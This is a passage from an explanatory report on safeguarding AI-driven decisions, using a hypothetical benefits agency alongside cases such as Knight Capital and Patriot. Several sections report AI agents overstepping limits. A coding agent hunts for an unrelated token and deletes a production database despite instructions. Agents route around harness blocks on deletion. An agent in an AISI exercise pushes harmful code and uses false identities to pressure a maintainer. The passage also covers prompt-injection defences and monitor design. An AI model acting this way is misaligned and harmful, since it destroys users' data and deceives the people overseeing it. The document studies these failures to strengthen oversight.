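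Changing the system's architecture can also reduce the trade-off. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system with a design similar to Biba's. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. Another model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any action that the security rules forbid for data from that source. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test set, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

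That is a modest sacrifice for much stronger protection, although somebody has to write good rules for each use. The design also leaves a gap for the benefits agency, because text hidden in a letter can still make the reading model report a false wage, even if it cannot make the software send a payment. Limiting what an agent may do blocks the payment, but catching the false wage takes an ordinary comparison with another record. That comparison works equally well whether the wrong figure came from an attacker, a payroll clerk's mistake or a blurred scan.

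### A data checklist for the benefits agency

Each failed check creates work for a caseworker. If the checks stopped 5% of claims, caseworkers would have 20 to examine each working day, which would take four hours at 12 minutes each. The agency has 20 hours of review time a day, so it could do this if it stopped spending three minutes on every claim. It should set its tolerances with those 20 hours in mind, and loosen any check that mostly stops correct claims.

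1. Record who supplied each document and how it arrived. Where the law allows, get wages directly from the employer or the tax authority.
2. Hash every document on arrival, before the software reads it, and keep the hashes where nobody who can edit the documents can change them.
3. Stop a claim if a required page is missing, a value is out of range, or nobody has confirmed the wage and address recently.
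4. Compare income with a second source for the same period. If the tax authority has only an annual total, compare it with a full year of payslips.
5. Treat a disagreement between sources as a question for a caseworker, and never as proof against the claimant.
6. Write down the unit, the period and the legal rule for every figure the software uses. Ask a caseworker to work out some awkward claims by hand, including one from a person who worked for half the year, and compare the results with the software's.
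7. Treat all text in uploaded documents as untrusted. Let the model that reads them return only fixed fields, such as amounts and dates, and run the other checks on those.
8. Ask the supplier where the software's training data came from and who verified it.
9. Put a known faulty record through each check every month, with a block to keep it from taking effect, and find out whether the check stops it.

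## Securing the decision and the action that follows

Even if the benefits agency's software reads the right payslip correctly, it could still propose an amount the law does not allow, or pay the same claim twice. A caseworker might notice either mistake. If nobody looks at the decision, the process around the software has to stop the mistake. Businesses had this problem long before they had computers, because an owner could not watch every payment.

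### The Clark–Wilson model

Clark and Wilson's procedure for turning unverified data into trusted data was part of a broader model of computer security they published in 1987. Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, based the model on bookkeepers' methods. They thought earlier research had favoured the secrecy the military needed over the integrity businesses needed. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides their policy into three parts: well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

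A *well-formed transaction* is an approved procedure that offers the only way to change a protected record. A bookkeeper who pays a bill enters the amount twice, once as money leaving the bank and once as a debt settled, so changing only one entry puts the books out of balance. The computer equivalent is a payment program that makes both entries or neither, and nobody can change a balance any other way.

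*Separation of duties* means that no single party can both propose and authorise a change. When a company buys goods, one employee places the order, another records the delivery, and the accounts department pays only if the order, delivery and invoice match. An employee who places a false order therefore cannot also record a false delivery. Clark and Wilson applied the same rule to software, so that whoever certifies a transaction program may not run it. An *audit trail* is a log that programs can add to but not alter, with enough detail to reconstruct each transaction.

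Separation of duties fails if the parties collude, since two employees who share the proceeds can invent both the order and the delivery. AI models can cause the same problem without colluding if they make the same mistake.

### From clerks to AI models

Under this arrangement, the agency's AI software could propose a decision but not carry it out. A separate program, which the AI cannot change, would check the proposal against the rules, and only that program could issue a payment or a refusal. Written instructions to the model are a poor substitute, because a language model usually follows its instructions but may not. The natural place for these checks is the software that turns a model's output into actions, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the *harness*.

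| Control | At the benefits agency | Error it stops | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, verified model version | Each server must prove by a hash that it runs the version the agency tested | An update or a faulty installation changes decisions unnoticed | Any error the tested version already makes |
| Rules outside the model | Ordinary code recalculates the entitlement | An amount the law does not allow | A correct calculation from a wrong wage |
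| Narrow permissions | The AI can propose a payment but cannot edit bank details | A hidden instruction in a letter redirects the money | A wrong amount sent to the right account |
| Spending and rate limits | Decisions pause after 60 refusals in a day | One fault affects hundreds of claims | A fault that affects a few claims a day |
| Staged execution | A new version decides 20 claims a day at first | A new fault reaches every claim at once | A fault that appears only in unusual claims |
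| Undo | Existing payments continue for two weeks after a decision to end them | Harm from an error that someone finds within two weeks | Harm from an error that nobody finds in time |
| Records | A log stores everything the software used and did | A repeat of the error, once staff have traced its cause | The original error |

The limit of 60 refusals assumes that the software normally refuses about 40 of the day's 400 claims. Chance alone would push the number above 60 less than once a year, so the limit would rarely interrupt normal work. If a fault made the software refuse everybody, the limit would stop it after 60 refusals, whether those took an hour or a second, and a person watching a screen couldn't guarantee that. But a fault in one large employer's payslips might add only eight refusals a day and never trigger the limit, so the agency also needs to count refusals by employer.

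Staging limits the damage from a new version while experts decide the same claims again. Suppose an update raised the rate of harmful errors from 1% to 10%. At 20 claims a day, the experts would expect to find ten harmful errors in the first week, after 20 hours of work. If the agency had used the update for every claim, it would have made 200 harmful errors that week. A rise from 1% to 2% would be too small to detect in a sample of 100 claims, so the agency should gradually increase the share of claims that a new version handles.

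Being able to undo an action helps only if the harm is reversible. The agency can correct a database entry in seconds, but it cannot reverse an eviction. Where the harm is permanent, the delay has to come before the action, and the decision has to be checked during that delay, because a delay alone makes claimants wait longer without correcting a mistake.

The log has to make it possible to reconstruct what information the software had when it acted. It must include the model version, the model's instructions, the documents it read, its exact output, the result of every rule check, and the action that followed. The output has to be saved with the inputs because a language model can give a different answer when run again on the same inputs. The AI must not be able to change or delete existing entries, only add new ones.

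### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in roughly 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a failure that began years earlier. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

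Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

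In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When trading began, orders that reached this server activated Power Peg, which kept sending new orders for shares the customers already had. In all, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, about 19,000 each.

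Knight had staged the installation over several days. But the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so before then the staging could only reveal errors in copying the files, and nobody checked for them.

Knight also had warnings from 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began sending staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those too.

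| Missing control | What Knight had instead | What the control would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Second check of the installation | One technician and no written procedure | Found the server without the new code |
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Checks on orders before they reached the router | Shown that the router was trading more than customers had asked for |
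| Automatic stop at a financial limit | A $2 million limit on the account, with no power to block orders | Stopped trading once the account passed its limit |
| Rule for disconnecting a faulty system | Technicians looking for the cause while trading continued | Ended the losses sooner |

A double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's loss, as the SEC thought, but a second technician might have made the same oversight, and the check would have caught only this kind of fault. Knight had already chosen a $2 million limit on its positions, but no software enforced it. An enforced limit would have worked whatever the cause. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, and if they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second.

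An earlier accident also supports limits that apply whatever the cause of an error. In October 2011 Knight left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise, much as NORAD had in 1979, and lost nearly $7.5 million. It then fixed that system without checking whether other systems could send bad orders. An automatic limit that is too tight can halt legitimate trading at a bad moment, but Knight's loss was large enough to justify many false stops. The firm also paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a 2010 rule that required such controls (SEC, 2013).

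### AI agents that damage files

Knight's router could make one kind of mistake very quickly, whereas an AI agent working on someone's computer can make many kinds, because it can usually run any command its user can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them do so. (YOLO, for "you only live once", is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking permission.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 158 describe confirmed harm. They come mostly from people who had a problem to report, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents cause damage.

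The researchers sorted the causes into three groups, and many reports had more than one.

| Source of the failure | Reports | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | 168 | Told to delete a file named "~", an agent deleted the user's home folder, for which "~" is the usual abbreviation |
| Safeguards in the harness | 218 | The harness blocked one way of deleting a file, and the agent used another |
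| The user's review | 105 | The user had turned on automatic approval |

Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of the 105 reports in the last row. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Paying more attention would have helped users little, because the request left out the information they needed. Prompt injection played a part in only 21 of the 290 reports.

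Many safeguards failed because they inspected the wording of commands. Software that blocks the standard command for deleting files must also block every other way to delete one, including a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues argue for protecting the file itself, so that a rule applies whichever command the agent uses. Clark and Wilson had the same idea when they allowed changes to a record only through approved transactions.

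Among reports that gave enough detail, 40% described a permanent loss of some or all of the data, and in 68% the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

The proposed remedy is YoloFS, a system that sits between the agent and the user's files. The agent works as usual, but its changes stay in a holding area until the user accepts them. The agent cannot accept its own changes. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists what changed, so the agent can spot and undo mistakes. Reading a password cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

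Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive effects. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the task, and it stayed in the holding area for the user to find. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less often.

This is an improvement because it replaces a stream of requests about obscure commands with one review of the actual changes. But the three remaining cases still depended on a careful user, and a user who approves everything automatically may accept the final list just as quickly. The researchers also tested their own system and included few destructive tasks. YoloFS protects only local files, so it can't reverse a command an agent sends to another company's computers.

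### A deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its main database to such a command on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing routine work in a test environment. When its login details did not work, the agent searched for others and found a *token* (a password for programs) in an unrelated file. With this token, the agent took nine seconds to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

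Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared too, and the latest backup that PocketOS could find was three months old. The agent was under written instructions not to take destructive actions unless the user asked for them.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any other. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but this delay didn't apply when a program sent the same command directly. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee confirmed this to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the delay now covers both routes. Railway also recovered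 PocketOS's data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway, and his account is one side of a dispute. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup elsewhere. But he is right that the main safeguard should not have been a written instruction. Whatever the agent's reason for trying to delete the volume, a token that worked only for web addresses would have made the deletion fail, and a 48-hour delay would have made it harmless.

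Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. A language model generates such an explanation afterwards, in the same way as any other text, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. An agent can also be wrong about the consequences. Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from July 2025, in which an agent from the company Replit wrote that a deleted database could not be restored, but its user then recovered the data himself. Investigators therefore need a log that separate software recorded at the time.

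### A second AI as checker

Ordinary code can recalculate an entitlement, but it can't judge whether a letter shows that a claimant has separated from her husband. A second AI model can read the letter and check the first model's judgment, much as a second employee does under a separation of duties. It also doesn't tire over many claims, as a human reviewer can. How much the check adds depends on how much the second model's mistakes differ from the first's.

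Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make the same errors, and so did the more accurate models, even when they were from different companies. The percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often that happens.

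*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often AI models get the same questions wrong. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

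Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, written φ, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × φ)

With nine models and a φ of 0.391, this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. More models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

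People often disagreed about these questions, so some "errors" may be defensible answers. A payslip leaves less room for interpretation. Still, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect in September, when ten models provided the equivalent of about 3.5 independent votes. Using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors.

Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested three leading models as checkers of agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. That is encouraging, but a low overlap can still be higher than chance would produce. If overlap means the errors both models made as a proportion of the errors either made, two independent checkers that were each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only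 about 5%.

The benefits agency can work out what this means for its limit of 100 uncaught errors. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20% of the software's 1,000 harmful errors, and an objection from either one stops a claim. An error gets through only if both miss it. If *q* is the share that each checker misses, then:

share both miss = *q*² + φ × *q* × (1 − *q*)

The table borrows its middle three correlations from Kohli's lowest pair, average and highest pair.

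| Correlation (φ) | Errors that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 |
| 0.161 | 66 |
| 0.391 | 103 |
| 0.603 | 136 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 200 |

One checker would let 200 errors through. An agency that assumed the checkers erred independently would expect a second one to cut this to 40, well within its limit. At Kohli's average correlation, 103 would get through, which is over the limit. The second checker catches 80% of errors when it works alone, but it would catch only about half of those the first one missed.

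Even so, 103 errors is far better than the 700 that the caseworkers let through. AI checkers are worth using if they really catch 80% of errors, but the agency has to measure the pair together. It can run seeded errors through both checkers and count how many both miss, so it doesn't have to assume anything about correlation.

The choice of checker also matters. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when nothing identified its source. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that checkers miss more of the wrong answers that strong models give, because those answers tend to be well organised and consistent. The agency should therefore retest the checkers whenever it upgrades the software they check.

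Adding a different method of checking may help more than adding another model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven AI judges with the result of a separate verification procedure. In cases where the judges had split four to three, accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points, although the number of effective votes barely changed. *JuryProbe* (2026) checks a panel's approvals against source documents when the judges may share a blind spot. At the agency, the second checker should at least see the original payslip and the tax record, not just the first model's summary.

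### When the authorised process is wrong

All these controls could work perfectly and still enforce a bad rule. Suppose Australia had run Robodebt with all of them. The government would have tested and locked the software, ordinary code would have applied the income-averaging rule exactly, and the log would have recorded each calculation. A second AI checking the debts against the rule would have confirmed them. A limit on the number of debt notices might have slowed the scheme, but the government wanted more notices and would have raised the limit.

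Clark and Wilson's model has the same gap. The computer ensures that only certified transactions run, but a person must certify that each one does the right thing. If that person approves an unlawful rule, the controls will apply it consistently and stop any clerk from quietly making an exception. An undo period helps little, because it can end years before a court rules against the scheme.

Checking the software's judgement is a separate problem. Suppose a benefit depends on whether a claimant had a good reason to leave her last job. The agency's records can show that the software read her doctor's letter and used the approved guidance, but not that it gave the letter the right weight. Two fair-minded officials might disagree about that. The agency could ask a caseworker to decide, but its caseworkers have only 20 hours a day between them, so it has to choose which claims they see.

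## Choosing where people review, approve and intervene

The benefits agency's caseworkers have 5,000 hours a year for 100,000 claims, or three minutes per claim. The agency could divide that time evenly, or give some claims much longer and others none. It could also have caseworkers act before they see the software's proposal, or after a decision has taken effect.

### Seven points at which a person can act

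| What the person does | Suitable speed | Reversibility | Volume | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides before seeing the AI's answer | Hours or days | Suits permanent harm | Low | Guesses, then switches to the AI's answer |
| Approves each action | Minutes or longer | Suits permanent harm | Low | Approves out of habit |
| Approves a plan | Minutes at the start, then machine speed | Suits steps that others can undo | Medium | Approves a vague plan, or the agent departs from it |
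| Handles escalated cases | Hours for those cases, no delay for the rest | The rest should be reversible | High | Never sees the dangerous case |
| Monitors, with a veto | Slow enough to notice, understand and stop | Must be stoppable | High, if alarms are few | Has too little time or information |
| Audits a sample | Days or weeks afterwards | Suits reversible harm | Very high | Misses rare errors, or finds them too late |
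| Hears appeals | Weeks afterwards | Suits reversible harm | Any, if few people appeal | Hears only from people who know how to appeal |

If the person does nothing, an action that needs approval waits, while an action subject to a veto goes ahead. This difference matters because an inattentive approver causes delay, whereas an inattentive monitor lets errors through.

The best protection against anchoring is for the caseworker to read the file and record a decision before seeing the software's proposal. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and a second person can review the case. But this takes as long as doing the work by hand, and the agency has only a quarter of the hours needed to do this for every claim. The agency should also store both the caseworker's first and final decisions, because someone who knows that an answer is coming may record a guess and then change it.

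Asking a person to approve each action works only if the request describes the action's effect and the person can do more than say yes or no. A caseworker who sees a payment of $412 that should be $421 may let it pass if the only alternative is to reject the whole claim. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer edit each use of a tool as well as approve or reject it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back to the person, who can then change the details or add missing facts.

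Approval fatigue limits how many requests are worth sending, so developers have tried to send fewer. OpenAI gave Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, three levels of control. Operator asked for confirmation before taking actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Singapore's government recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and anything outside limits the user has set. These triggers are sensible, but software has to detect each one, and it may miss that an action is unusual or irreversible.

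Reviewing a plan lets a person make one larger decision instead of many small ones. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they read the plans. Suppose an agent at the benefits agency proposes to correct the addresses on 300 claims after a town renumbers its streets. A caseworker can judge that plan in a few minutes, whereas 300 separate requests would take all day. The approval means little unless other software restricts the agent to the plan, for example by blocking changes to any field except the address.

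Audits and appeals come too late for the first people harmed, but an audit can still help people affected later. If an auditor finds one misread payslip, the agency can search for every claim with the same fault and correct them all. Audits therefore work well for errors with a shared cause, but poorly for an eviction, because they come too late to prevent it.

### Dividing 300,000 minutes

The agency's other main option is escalation, in which software ranks claims by risk and caseworkers see only the riskiest. In the same 300,000 minutes, they could spend 15 minutes on each of 20,000 claims, or 80 a day. If those claims contain 700 of the year's 1,000 harmful errors, and 15 minutes with the original documents lets caseworkers find 85% of those errors, they would catch 595, almost twice as many as they catch now.

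| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors that take effect | Review minutes per error caught | Highest permitted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes on every claim | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1 in 700 |
| Fifteen minutes on the 20,000 riskiest | 595 | 405 | 504 | 1 in 405 |
| The same, if the ranking is no better than chance | 170 | 830 | 1,765 | 1 in 830 |

The bottom row shows what happens if the ranking becomes corrupted and caseworkers review a random fifth of the claims. That fifth contains only 200 errors, and caseworkers who find 85% of them catch 170. They work as carefully as before, but the agency ends up worse off than when it gave every claim three minutes.

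Selective review also reduces the errors that reviewers introduce, because they see fewer correct proposals. If they wrongly reverse 1% of the correct proposals they see, they add 193 errors a year under selective review, compared with 990 when they review every claim. With selective review, the agency would make about 600 wrong decisions a year, compared with 1,690 under the present arrangement and 1,000 with no review. With the corrupted ranking, it would make 1,028, slightly more than with no review.

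The integrity of decisions under selective review therefore depends largely on the *selector*, the software that ranks the claims. Selective review beats three-minute reviews only if the selector places at least 353 of the 1,000 errors in the top fifth, because 85% of 353 is 300. Even with a perfect selector, caseworkers would miss 15% of the errors, leaving 150 when the agency's limit is 100. The agency therefore needs better software as well as better use of its staff.

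The selector should rely on different evidence from the software it checks. If the benefits software reads a monthly wage as a weekly one and also rates its own confidence, it may report high confidence in the wrong figure and send the claim through without review. A mismatch with the tax record or an objection from an AI checker that has read the original payslip would be a better signal. The selector should also consider how much harm an error would do. A caseworker should review a claim with a 2% chance of a wrongful eviction before one with a 5% chance of a week's delay.

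### Why a random sample is still needed

If caseworkers see only the claims that the selector sends them, they cannot discover the errors it misses. The number of corrections they make is a poor measure of how well the selector works, because it would fall if the ranking failed or if the software improved.

Suppose the agency uses 2,000 of its 20,000 long reviews on a random sample of the remaining claims, about eight a day. Caseworkers should find six to eight errors a year in this sample if the ranking works, and about 17 if it has become no better than chance. Sampling would reduce the errors caught from about 595 a year to about 540, but the agency needs the sample to tell whether it is catching 540 or only 170.

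A sample that small takes months to reveal a problem, but seeded errors can reveal one faster. The agency can run 100 copies of claims with known mistakes through the ranking and count how many land in the top fifth. About 70 should, compared with about 20 if the ranking is no better than chance. The test takes no caseworker time, so the agency can repeat it every week.

Seeded errors cannot replace the random sample, because somebody has to think of each mistake before planting it. Only a random sample gives the agency a chance of finding a type of error that nobody expected. It also helps when the agency retrains the selector, because a selector trained only on past corrections will keep sending caseworkers to the kinds of claims they used to check. With the random sample, a fraudster who works out what makes a claim look safe still faces about a 1 in 40 chance that a caseworker will open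 it.

### Can more review make a system less safe?

The agency's caseworkers have limited time, so they catch more errors when they review fewer claims. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reaches a similar result for AI agents by assuming that reviewers tire. He simulated a guard, a program that scores each action's risk and sends actions above a threshold to a person.

Turan wrote a list of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them hard to judge, and labelled each one safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. His simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches a set number of reviews, called its capacity. Each review after that lowers its reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum at the 65th review and from then on misses four in five dangerous actions.

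A dangerous action can go ahead because the guard never escalated it or because a tired reviewer approved it. Escalating more actions means the guard misses fewer dangerous ones, but it also tires the reviewer, who is then more likely to approve one. Turan varied the escalation threshold to find the setting that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the guard escalates everything |
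|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, a guard that escalates every action to the reviewer is always worse than one that escalates roughly two-thirds of them. An attacker can also exploit it by sending enough harmless requests to exhaust the reviewer before sending a harmful one. With a reviewer capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that escalated 26% of routine actions let no harmful action through until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless ones.

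The figure of two-thirds is not a general target, because Turan states that it follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, and he tested no human reviewers. His simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first and never recovers from fatigue, while real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh and can take breaks. The mix of actions probably matters too. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, needed approval or a block, so a guard that escalated much less than that would have had to let dangerous actions through. At the benefits agency, where 1% of proposals are harmful errors, the best share to escalate could be far lower.

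Turan also had three versions of a language model label the same actions, one told to act as a cautious reviewer, one as a pragmatic reviewer and one as a strict reviewer. The pragmatic version labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people disagree as much, an organisation has to settle what counts as dangerous before it can tune a guard. Turan limits this point to matters of judgement. The agency can measure its selector against the truth for wages, because a payslip has a correct reading, but perhaps not for whether a claimant had a good reason to leave her job.

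### What review costs

Organisations have a financial reason to review less, whatever the effect on errors. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the costs that vary with use for a bank's customer service AI agent, while running the model accounts for only 20% to 25%. When banks use agents to sign up new customers, McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of cases. The upper figure matches the agency's 20,000 claims in 100,000.

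McKinsey does not explain how it arrived at these figures, and it sells advice on the subject. A large share also does not necessarily mean that oversight is excessive. If review costs $3 a case and the model costs $1, review is 75% of the total. If the model's price then halves, review rises to 86% of the total, even though the time spent on it hasn't changed. As models get cheaper, review will increasingly look like the obvious thing to cut.

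The useful figure is the review time spent per error caught. At the agency, moving caseworkers to the riskiest claims cuts this from 1,000 minutes to 504, with no change in the budget. Singapore's financial regulator encourages this approach by urging banks, in its guidelines, to match their controls to the risk, a software executive writes in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. He adds that a checkpoint may still be necessary for accountability even if reviewers rarely change anything there.

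### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Monitoring with a veto is the least demanding way to keep a person involved, because the person acts only when something goes wrong. It also fails most easily when events move fast. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, although soldiers were supervising it both times.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army at first advised against automatic mode. It came to trust the mode after using it in 1991 against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which fly too fast for people to direct each step of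 the defence.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The display showed it coming straight at the battery's crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) records that the crew had about one minute to decide and that they launched the Patriot missile themselves. They therefore had more than a veto, but very little information on which to base a different decision.

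The Tornado's identification system should have answered a coded radio signal, but it had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery could have tried a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They had one radar and a computer that the Army had trained them to trust, whereas the officers who rejected the false alarm of 1979 had a second set of sensors and several minutes. The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

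Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire without a second check. The arrangement failed at the next false alarm, when radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it. The officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had taught them.

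*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the campaign, two of which were friendly. The error rate is much lower when measured against the number of opportunities for error. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine attacking missiles. The batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur at least once.

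Taking the decision away from the batteries also failed to solve the problem. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own approval for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive before approval can be given, so in Hawley's view the rule removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. The automatic system had done its main job well. The batteries had engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage or casualties.

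The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is more doubtful, and thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The British inquiry suggests tightening the computer's classification criteria, which would place less demand on the crew. Patriot's criteria were very broad, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought that criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much tighter. Where a person has a minute or less, improving the classification probably helps more than asking the person to be more alert.

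A veto is realistic only if a person has time to notice a problem, understand it and stop the action before it does harm. If the benefits agency keeps paying for two weeks after a decision to end a benefit, a caseworker has two weeks to intervene, but if payments stop at once, the caseworker has no time to prevent the harm.

### Evidence that the system does not control

More time would not have helped the Patriot crew much without another source of information. Reviewers need such a source even more when the system under review may be trying to win their approval, as an AI agent was in July 2026.

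The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cyber security exercise with open internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent offered harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

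AISI does not say what the maintainer based the refusal on, but a maintainer of an open project can read the proposed code instead of relying on the contributor's description. If the maintainer had seen only a summary and messages of support, the agent would have controlled all the evidence. Several supporters add no evidence if the same agent invented them, just as several AI checkers add little if they share the same errors.

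One refusal is weak evidence that human review works in general, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. The exercise also took place under unusual conditions, and AISI cannot yet say how far the agent understood that its targets were real. Still, the case supports showing the reviewer, for any approval, the action itself and at least one fact from a source the proposer could not have written. For example, a caseworker who doubts an employer's letter should call the number in the business register, because a forger could have put their own number on the letter.

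AISI's supervision of the agents was slower than the maintainer's. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and a general security alarm drew attention to it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Their ability to stop the runs was of no use until somebody noticed the problem. AISI now plans to monitor such tests as they run, with software that can block actions outside the agreed limits.

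### Decisions reserved for people

So far, this section has covered where to place people based on how many errors they would catch. Some argue that certain decisions should stay with people even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, so that an official can make exceptions and is answerable for the outcome.

Reserving decisions for people can increase errors, and the benefits agency can estimate by how much. Suppose caseworkers alone make the 1,000 decisions a year that could cause a family to lose its home, and they get 3% wrong where the software would get 1% wrong. The agency would then make 20 more wrong decisions a year in its most serious cases. Anyone defending the rule has to explain to those 20 families why a person should decide their cases even though the software would make fewer mistakes.

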